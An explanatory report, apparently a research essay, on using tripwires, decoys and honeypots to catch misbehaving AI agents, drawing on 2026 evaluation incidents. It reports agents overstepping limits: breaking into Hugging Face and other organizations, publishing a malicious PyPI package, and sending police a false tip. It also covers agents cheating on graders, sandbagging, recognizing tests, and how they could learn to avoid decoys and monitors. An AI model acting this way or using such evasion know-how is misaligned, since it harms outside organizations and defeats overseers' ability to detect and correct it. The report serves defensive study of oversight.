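Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, at most five days after it began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to get serious signals to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so part of the delay may have been time spent waiting for a person to respond.

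Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered its July 19 alert. OpenAI staff made the connection the next day, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI had at least three warnings before July 8, so a lack of alarms wasn't the main problem. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board. The on-call staff may have let the test continue in June because scanning a network looks like normal work in a hacking test. A list of permitted targets would have made it clear that this activity was out of bounds, since the package server wouldn't have been on it.

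OpenAI could also have made the package server read-only for agents, which needed it only for downloads. The first note would then have been logged in May as a refused write, giving responders a clear violation to investigate two months before the break-in. The agents might still have found another way to communicate, as they did in July after OpenAI restricted the server.

A decoy credential might have worked here as well. On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and checked which allowed changes, much as Grafana's attacker checked the stolen keys. Agents had also been collecting credentials from the package server since June, so a decoy there could have set off an alarm before any agent reached Hugging Face.

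### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own agents' misbehavior within three days, partly by luck. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it, but the project's maintainer refused.

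The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. The agent happened to be using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection, AISI might not have noticed the behavior until much later.

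AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It could have allowed downloads but set an alarm for whenever an agent created an account or posted something. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the harness would have had to route the traffic through software that could read each request to detect these actions. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its evaluations.

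### Incidents found in old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Agents had broken into the systems of three real organizations, in one case after mistaking a real package registry for part of a simulation. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error at an outside testing partner had left it open.

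The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, close to the 10 in 100,000 assumed in the earlier base-rate example. At such low rates, checking a sample can easily miss every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

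In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the full search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This turned up no further incidents of similar severity. The four known incidents involved seven runs, so the search for internet access flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs.

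A much simpler check could have prevented all four incidents. Before each test, the harness could have tried to reach an outside address and canceled the test if the connection succeeded. A tripwire on outgoing connections would have been a good backup. It would have caused few false alarms, because a sealed sandbox should have no outside connections except to the model.

A network tripwire also doesn't depend on what the agent believes or writes. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three original incidents, the monitors that reviewed the agents' reasoning afterwards missed the package registry case because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the same kinds of behavior. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network setup before every evaluation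 and to tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds.

### A false police tip

In another Anthropic test, the agents were supposed to have internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip that described seeing someone near the scene.

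Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it only from Anthropic. They criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

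Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a restriction on data. Anthropic considers all of these much less severe than the earlier break-ins. But in one respect the tip was harder to detect than a break-in. The agent was supposed to visit and use websites, so an alarm on internet access would have gone off in every session.

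If the test's instructions had banned all form submissions and the harness had blocked them, each attempt would have been a clear violation and none would have reached a real organization. If the test required agents to fill in forms, Anthropic could have used copies of the websites. In October the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

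### Traces in public records

Outside researchers from Transluce, an AI research organization, and several other groups have found agents that their developers had not reported. The researchers studied the public records of web services that agents had used as go-betweens.

One of these services was urlquery.net, which checks web pages for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents trying to get around limits on their internet access. The activity went back to at least March 6, more than six months before the researchers published on September 23. They linked some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

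A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported similar activity through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch pages on request. On June 17, agents used it to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. The requests matched a question in a Google benchmark about school counselors and race-related bullying in four states, so the agents were probably just trying to look up a statistic. On September 25, 100 days after the requests, the researchers told the department, which said it had seen no effect on its services.

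More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", which pointed to OpenAI. The tag worked much like the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, though apparently nobody intended it to. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which carried attacks, but the evidence was weaker and they did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. If developers put a unique identifier in every request their agents sent, website owners would know whom to contact. An agent could remove the identifier, though, unless the harness added it after the request had left the sandbox.

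The developer could have noticed the June activity from its volume alone, since the question needed only a few numbers. However, a log that listed only destinations would have shown a web archive, a reasonable place to look for information. Only the full address of each request would have revealed that the real target was a government website.

Website owners have also reported incidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but got no private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. The events happened about three months after the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so publicity alone had not kept test agents away from real targets.

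### Honeypots on the open internet

In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov put a decoy server on the internet to detect attacks by AI agents. They tested visitors for signs of a language model, such as following instructions hidden in the server's replies and responding faster than a person could. Over roughly three months, they recorded about 8.1 million hacking attempts, eight of which appeared to come from AI agents.

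That rate, about one in a million, is weak evidence of how common such agents are now, because AI agents have improved greatly since 2024 and newer ones may pass unnoticed. A honeypot that relied on hidden instructions would have counted the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments as ordinary visitors, because those agents did not follow the planted instruction.

Like Tracebit's canaries, these honeypots mainly catch agents that search widely. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to their test, so they had no reason to visit a random server. But in one of the incidents Anthropic found, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets, so it was much more likely to encounter a honeypot.

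### Incidents nobody noticed

These detection times cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Any list of incidents compiled on August 31 would have missed the police tip, which was already six weeks old. Other incidents from the same months may still be undiscovered, and if so, the true delays are longer than the known cases suggest.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its first three because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search, so the cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 doesn't show that agents had started to misbehave more often.

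Comparing two searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its widest search found those three and one more. The usual formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none are missing. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the widest search, and both searches relied on Claude to review stored transcripts, so both could have missed an incident that Claude tends to overlook.

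Collections of incidents are selective in other ways. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from METR's own evaluations, which staff chose as the most interesting after a quick review. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, so they include only incidents that somebody noticed and decided to write about. A list like this shows what agents can do, but not how often they do it.

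Calculating violation rates would require developers to publish how many sessions they checked and how many violations they found. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container. In a follow-up letter on September 2, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not addressed the question.

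The known incidents probably overrepresent misbehavior that is easy to notice. Most of them involved real outside organizations, and several produced heavy or unusual network traffic. If an agent weakens a test in a company's own repository, it causes no such traffic, and no outsider would notice and complain. A company could get some idea of how much of this its reviewers miss by adding staged examples to its normal logs.

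## Evidence on whether agents learn where the tripwires are

An agent could learn to avoid an operator's decoys in four ways:

- It infers from its surroundings that an object is a trap, or that the whole session is a test.
- Its training data included published descriptions of decoys.
- It keeps notes between sessions, or other agents share theirs.
- Its developer trained it on sessions in which taking the bait lowered its score.

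### Clues in the surroundings

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, could find out from inside a sandbox (*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*). AISI blocked almost all network access and prompted the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of an employee who was running it, and worked out which cloud provider it was on. It also reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research from the names of more than a thousand models. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information.

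The agent combined these facts with what it already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Because AISI had asked it to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent can discover, but not how often one would investigate unprompted while fixing a test. An agent that knows who runs a sandbox would also still need to learn much more to tell which of its files is bait.

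Removing the revealing details may not help, as AISI warns that an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test. Tracebit's agents noticed that an early simulated cloud account was fake, and Tracebit now gives each simulated company a coherent business with matching documents, backups and working code. Decoys in a live system have an advantage because everything around them is real, so only the decoy has to be convincing.

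### Telling a test from real work

Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes their finding that leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction inside six models. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts using a model's internal activity. For every model, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, test prompts may be written differently from real ones, so the result doesn't prove that the models identified them as tests.

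Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card (the safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the card gives little indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

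Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two other developers' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Models seem to write about grading or oversight much less often in real use. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show that it knew it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. These rates cover only what models wrote down, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 43%.

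A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. When the hints appear but the reasoning never mentions a test, the model has probably recognized one silently. This method works only on a model trained for the purpose, so it can't show how often ordinary models recognize tests silently.

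### How recognition changes behavior

Agents in the *AutoHoney* experiments usually schemed less when they recognized a test, though some schemed anyway. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Some of the increase in misbehavior could be a side effect of interfering with the model, but the direction is consistent with the *AutoHoney* results.

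*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

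A model that suspects a test may try to do what it thinks the testers want, which would explain these findings. A model that sees a locked folder as a test of obedience would leave it alone, while one that sees it as a test of resourcefulness might try to get in. A honeypot could therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

The newest models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added a sentence to a honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement did not. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the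 results very tentative.

According to peralice, Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, and peralice's overall impression was that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, much of the improvement on honeypots came from recognizing them, which is worrying for anyone who relies on decoys.

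### What models have read

Models have absorbed some of the AI safety literature. In five of OpenAI's tests for scheming, its o3 model used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. METR noticed the same pattern in GPT-5, and AISI's agent likewise drew on what it knew about AISI.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models may act more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention a test.

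There is less evidence that models can use what they have read to find decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a finding that an attacking agent correctly identified common open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, but in only 19% without them. In that study, at least, knowledge from training was a poor substitute for specific instructions. Published designs also describe kinds of trap, so they don't reveal which key in a particular repository is fake unless the operator has copied the names and locations from the publication.

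### Notes and messages between agents

Agents that keep notes or communicate could warn each other about a trap. OpenAI's agents left each other notes before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warns that a parent agent may notice when a honeytoken stops its subagent. No one reported that an agent in either case told another where a decoy was.

Tracebit starts every run from a blank copy. This makes the runs comparable, but it also means the catch rates apply only to agents with no memory of earlier alarms.

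Memory shared between sessions could greatly reduce the number of alarms a decoy triggers. Suppose misaligned agents work through 1,000 consecutive sessions, with a 60% chance in each session of touching a certain decoy. Without memory, the operator gets about 600 alarms. If the first agent to touch the decoy writes down where it is, and all later agents read the note and avoid the decoy, the operator gets one alarm.

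This assumes that the agent notices the alarm. An agent can record a blocked request in its notes, but it can't record a silent alert it never sees. Operators who use blocking tripwires should therefore check their agents' saved notes for mentions of the tripwires.

Researchers could directly measure whether agents learn where decoys are by giving them a notes file that they keep between sessions and running them many times in two environments. The decoys would stay in place in the first environment and move between sessions in the second. If agents touched decoys less often over time only in the first environment, they would probably be remembering the locations.

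### Training on traps

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If taking the bait lowers the score, a model can improve its score by the same amount either by respecting boundaries or by getting better at recognizing bait.

Models can also become more aware of tests without any traps in training. OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve its capabilities and contained no alignment tests. During that stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share of capability tests that it mistook for alignment tests stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started to call everything an alignment test.

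Later training had mixed effects. One test tempted the model to falsify a log. Between the end of the capability stage and the model's release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test for sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehavior from 1.7% to 10.8%.

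The fall in misaligned use on Siren, after Anthropic added training on boundaries, could likewise reflect better behavior or better recognition of bait.

OpenAI also warns about a slower form of selection, over several generations of models. When a developer catches misbehavior in real use, it often turns the case into a new evaluation and improves its models until they pass. Misbehavior that nobody catches doesn't go through this process, so the misbehavior that remains could increasingly be the kind that monitors miss.

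Some evidence is encouraging. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and made evaluations from the failures it had observed. Improving the model on those evaluations also made it behave more safely in real use. This is better evidence than another test score, but it covers only misbehavior that OpenAI's monitoring noticed.

### The case against trusting silence

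A skeptic's main objection is that decoys miss the most dangerous agents, because the abilities that make an agent dangerous, such as understanding its situation and planning ahead, also help it recognize a trap. Operators will then take the lack of alarms as a sign of safety. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a blog post that supports decoys, acknowledges this problem. It describes the most dangerous case as an AI that avoids the entire detection system without leaving a trace, so that people realize the traps have failed only when it is too late to contain it.

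A high catch rate could be misleading if the most dangerous agents avoid the decoys. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 misaligned agents, of which 90 are careless and would each do one unit of damage, and 10 are careful and would each do 100. Decoys that catch 90% of the careless agents and none of the careful ones would catch 81% of all the agents but prevent only 81 of 1,090 units of damage, or about 7%. After the operator removes the caught agents, alarms become rarer, but the average remaining agent is more dangerous because 10 of the remaining 19 are careful, compared with 10 of the original 100.

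This is a strong argument against relying on the absence of alarms, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from alarms that do go off. It also assumes that agents that can recognize a trap will avoid it, which current models often don't. Some of *AutoHoney*'s agents took bait they had recognized, and the models in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire usually did the same. Less capable agents can also do real damage, as at Hugging Face, so catching them is worthwhile. But the rise in Anthropic's awareness figures suggests that the skeptic's case will get stronger.

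Operators can check whether agents recognize decoys by comparing how often they open the decoys and the real files next to them. An honest agent that searches a whole folder should open both about equally often. If agents keep opening the real files and skipping the decoys, they have probably learned to recognize the decoys, whatever their motives.

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* also suggests planting a range of traps, from obvious to well hidden. If alarms stopped at the obvious traps but continued at the hidden ones, the agent would more likely have learned to recognize the obvious traps than to behave better. If alarms stopped at all of them, the operator still couldn't be sure which it had learned.

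### Changing the decoys

One reply to the skeptic is to give each environment its own decoys and replace them often. A random string appears in no published design, and an agent's notes about it become useless once it changes. In the example with 1,000 sessions, moving the decoy after every 100 sessions would raise the number of alarms from one to ten, and moving it after every alarm would restore all 600 alarms.

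This is a good defense against agents that remember or have read about specific decoys, but it does much less against an agent that judges for itself whether each object is a decoy. Training a model on many different traps could strengthen that skill, because the model could no longer rely on remembering particular ones.

### Alarms on real boundaries

A tripwire doesn't need to be hidden if it monitors an action that the misbehavior requires. For example, an agent can't send data out of a sandbox without making a connection, even if it knows that connections trigger an alarm. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

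Knowing about the alarm can still help an agent if there is an unguarded route, like the one OpenAI's agents found in July 2026. Unlike a simple rule against outside connections, a classifier also has to interpret what the agent is doing to recognize an attempt.

This seems to be the best answer to the skeptic when the harm requires crossing a known boundary. It doesn't cover misbehavior inside the boundary, such as an agent adding a special case to the refund code, which involves only files it has permission to edit.

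### Keeping some traps out of training

A developer can keep some kinds of trap out of training and use them to test whether an improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model misbehaved in 30% of the training scenarios before training and 3% afterwards. If it also misbehaves in about 3% of the held-out scenarios, it has probably learned to respect boundaries in general. If the held-out rate is still 25%, it has mostly learned to recognize the training scenarios.

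Keeping the traps separate is difficult. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that Anthropic uses Siren before deployment to identify concerning behavior and decide what to address. This is sensible, but if the results guide the next round of training, later scores on the same test become less independent. A developer would need some traps whose results never influence which version of a model it chooses.

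Reserving traps also doesn't prevent a model from getting better at recognizing tests in general, as o3 did without training on any alignment tests. If the model also recognizes the reserved traps, a low rate of misbehavior on them is weak evidence that it behaves well when it doesn't suspect a test.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes tests that start from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. These tests should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual use than invented scenarios. But ordinary conversations rarely contain a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and adding one makes them less realistic.

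### Public traps in secret places

Operators can't easily keep the existence of decoys secret, because developers and security companies discuss them openly. Tracebit's *Context Bombs as defense against offensive AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI recommends deception against attacking agents, Anthropic uses honeypots in its security program, and Google DeepMind has proposed them for detecting misaligned agents. One commenter on *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* objected that such posts may end up in the training data of the agents that honeypots are meant to catch. Another replied that operators can keep a honeypot's design and location secret while publishing whether anything has accessed it.

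Bowen and colleagues borrowed this standard from encryption. For an operator's own agents, the secret is which objects are decoys. This works only if the decoys are hard to tell from real objects. Otherwise, an agent that knows decoys exist has a reason to look for them.

Public knowledge might also deter agents. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) goes further and proposes making real deployments resemble safety tests. An agent that hides its misalignment until it is sure it is in real use may never act on it if it can never be sure. The paper presents this as an idea for discussion and notes that nobody has rigorously measured how well models recognize real use.

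The results with Fable 5.2 suggest that a model can behave better when it believes it is in a test, but this belief had little effect on Fable 5.1. Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that a model could even behave worse if it guesses the wrong purpose for the test. OpenAI also warns that if a model behaves well only because it expects monitoring, it may misbehave whenever it wrongly believes that nobody is watching.

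### What a cautious agent gives up

Traps may hinder an agent even if it avoids all of them. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* argues that the possibility of honeypots makes rogue agents devote resources to detecting and avoiding them. An agent that can't perfectly tell real objects from fakes also has to pass up some real ones to avoid every fake.

Suppose an environment contains 90 real keys and 10 fakes. A cautious agent rejects nine of the fakes, but also 27 of the real keys because they look suspicious. That leaves 63 real keys and one fake. If it uses ten of these at random, it has a 16% chance of setting off an alarm, compared with 67% if it had picked ten of the original 100 at random. But it has lost access to 30% of what the real keys protect, and it will still set off the alarm if it uses every remaining key.

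Decoys hinder an agent much less if it needs only one key, because it can choose the one it trusts most. Even if it picks at random from the 64 that are left, its chance of setting off the alarm is under 2%. Decoys therefore make it hard for a careful agent to take over many accounts unnoticed, but they do little to stop it from misusing one.

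## What traps cost: fakes, honesty and trust

Traps can do harm even when they work. An agent that often encounters fake keys, companies and websites may come to treat real ones as fake. And if developers regularly deceive their models, the models may treat the developers' honest statements as false too.

### A real attack in a supposed simulation

The package-registry break-in that Anthropic found in its old transcripts is the clearest example of an agent treating something real as a fake. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. It had wrongly been told that it had no internet access. It found a document describing a Python package that someone at the company would regularly install. Nobody had registered a package with that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so Mythos 5 decided to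 publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it.

While trying to open a PyPI account, the agent ran into a bot check and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But according to Anthropic's first report, from July 2026, it then decided that it was still in a simulation. It didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the systems' correct 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

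Mythos 5 took about 1,300 more actions to get the package published. Fifteen real systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed it. Mythos 5 thought these systems were scripted parts of the exercise. One scanner leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

### A mistake or an excuse

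In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the registry was simulated, and called the case closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew the claim about Claude's belief. It now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward conclusions that let the model continue.

When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognize the evidence but mostly didn't during the task.

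The researchers also went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

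If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was mistaken, strong evidence of its mistake should have made it attack less often. The simulation seems to have been largely an excuse, which stopped working when undeniable evidence made it implausible.

Believing the situation was real or fake mattered more for the internal research model that broke into another company's systems. That model eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped. When researchers reran the session from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

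In Anthropic's later tests, the monitor that missed the package-registry case flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

### What models learn from fakes

A test can affect later behavior only through an agent's notes or a model's training. So most of the evidence on whether fakes encourage this kind of reasoning comes from training, where models spend much of their time in simulated environments.

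Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. It found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that its surroundings were fake. In one, it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design flaws. The model was right that the websites were fake, but it could have learned that harmful actions are acceptable whenever a situation looks simulated.

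The evidence that Mythos 5 learned this is weak. In the affected group of tasks, the rate of the behavior fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its training, about 0.21%, yet it behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's later tests. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Artificial environments can also teach a model to accept failure. Anthropic builds versions of ordinary tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting that it can't complete them. Starting from a partly trained Mythos 5, researchers trained one version with more of these environments. It averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The test used only 12 scenarios, but it suggests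 that the number of artificial environments matters less than whether the model can misbehave in them without being penalized.

### Suspicion in a live system

A live decoy could give an agent the same excuse. Suppose the agent in the running example finds an administrator's key and suspects it is bait. If it wants to avoid detection, it has a reason to leave the key alone, but if it is mainly worried about doing harm, it may conclude that the key opens nothing and is safe to try. The decoy would still raise an alarm, but the agent might apply the same reasoning to a real key.

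Operators can remove the excuse by telling agents that using a key outside their task is a violation even if the key is fake. Another incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, suggests that this could help. The model had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made little difference. When researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. An explicit ban in the instructions reduced the share to zero.

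A rule may work only if the agent has read it recently. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model was already well into an attack, so a rule given at the start of an ordinary task might stay effective for longer. A harness could repeat the rule whenever the agent is about to use a new credential.

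Giving a model a way to stop also helps. The internal research model had lost access to its assigned target before it attacked anyone else. When researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, in every run it used the command within four turns of losing the target.

### Offers that a model can believe

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues for honesty toward AIs. If developers accidentally create an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, they may want to make a deal with it. For example, they could offer it computing time, or money for a cause it favors, to reveal that it is misaligned or to do its best on a test of dangerous abilities. But developers control almost everything the AI sees and remembers, and they often test models in invented situations, so the AI could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test and that nobody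 will honor it.

Fake offers can lead an AI to refuse genuine ones. Suppose a developer offers to pay an AI for confessing. The AI values the payment at 10 and expects to lose 4 by confessing, because the developer will stop using it. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 40% likely to be genuine. If developers make nine fake offers for every genuine one, and the AI can't tell them apart, the chance is 10%, so it will refuse the genuine offer too.

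In this example, only fake offers give the AI reason to doubt genuine ones. A fake key in a configuration folder doesn't, as long as the AI can distinguish finding a key from receiving an offer. Finnveden likewise thinks that honeypots need not ruin a developer's credibility. The bigger problem is behavioral research that places models in many kinds of invented situations, including fake deals.

Finnveden proposes three policies that developers could combine:

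- Never deceive a model about deals, or stage situations that closely resemble one.
- Choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present.
- Compensate models for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

In the example, full compensation would make it safe for the AI to accept even a fake offer. But the AI would have to believe the promise of compensation, which raises the same problem. As a partial answer, Finnveden suggests that companies make their commitments publicly. Future models would then encounter years of discussion about these commitments in their training data, and that discussion would be hard to fake.

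Researchers have already set precedents for both breaking and keeping deals with models. Finnveden criticizes an experiment in the "sleeper agents" paper, a study of hidden misbehavior, because the researchers offered a model something like a deal and didn't follow through when it confessed. Ryan Greenblatt later offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models.

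Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a company. Staff would place important statements between special tags, and the company would commit not to lie inside them, with narrow exceptions. It would remove the tags from customers' messages, log every authorized use and review the log each quarter. According to the draft, the policy could make evaluation awareness worse, because a model that keeps it in mind may be more aware that a scenario without the tags could be false.

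Anthropic has its own reasons to want Claude to believe what it says. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which describes the values and behavior it wants from Claude and which it uses in training. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude and included its reasons as well as its rules. It hopes future models will see an "honest and sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation". These explanations are less useful if Claude doubts them, yet staged tests such as Siren work best when Claude misunderstands its situation. Anthropic could run such tests and still be believed if Claude could tell the company's sincere statements from the details of a test. Forethought's tags are meant to make that possible.

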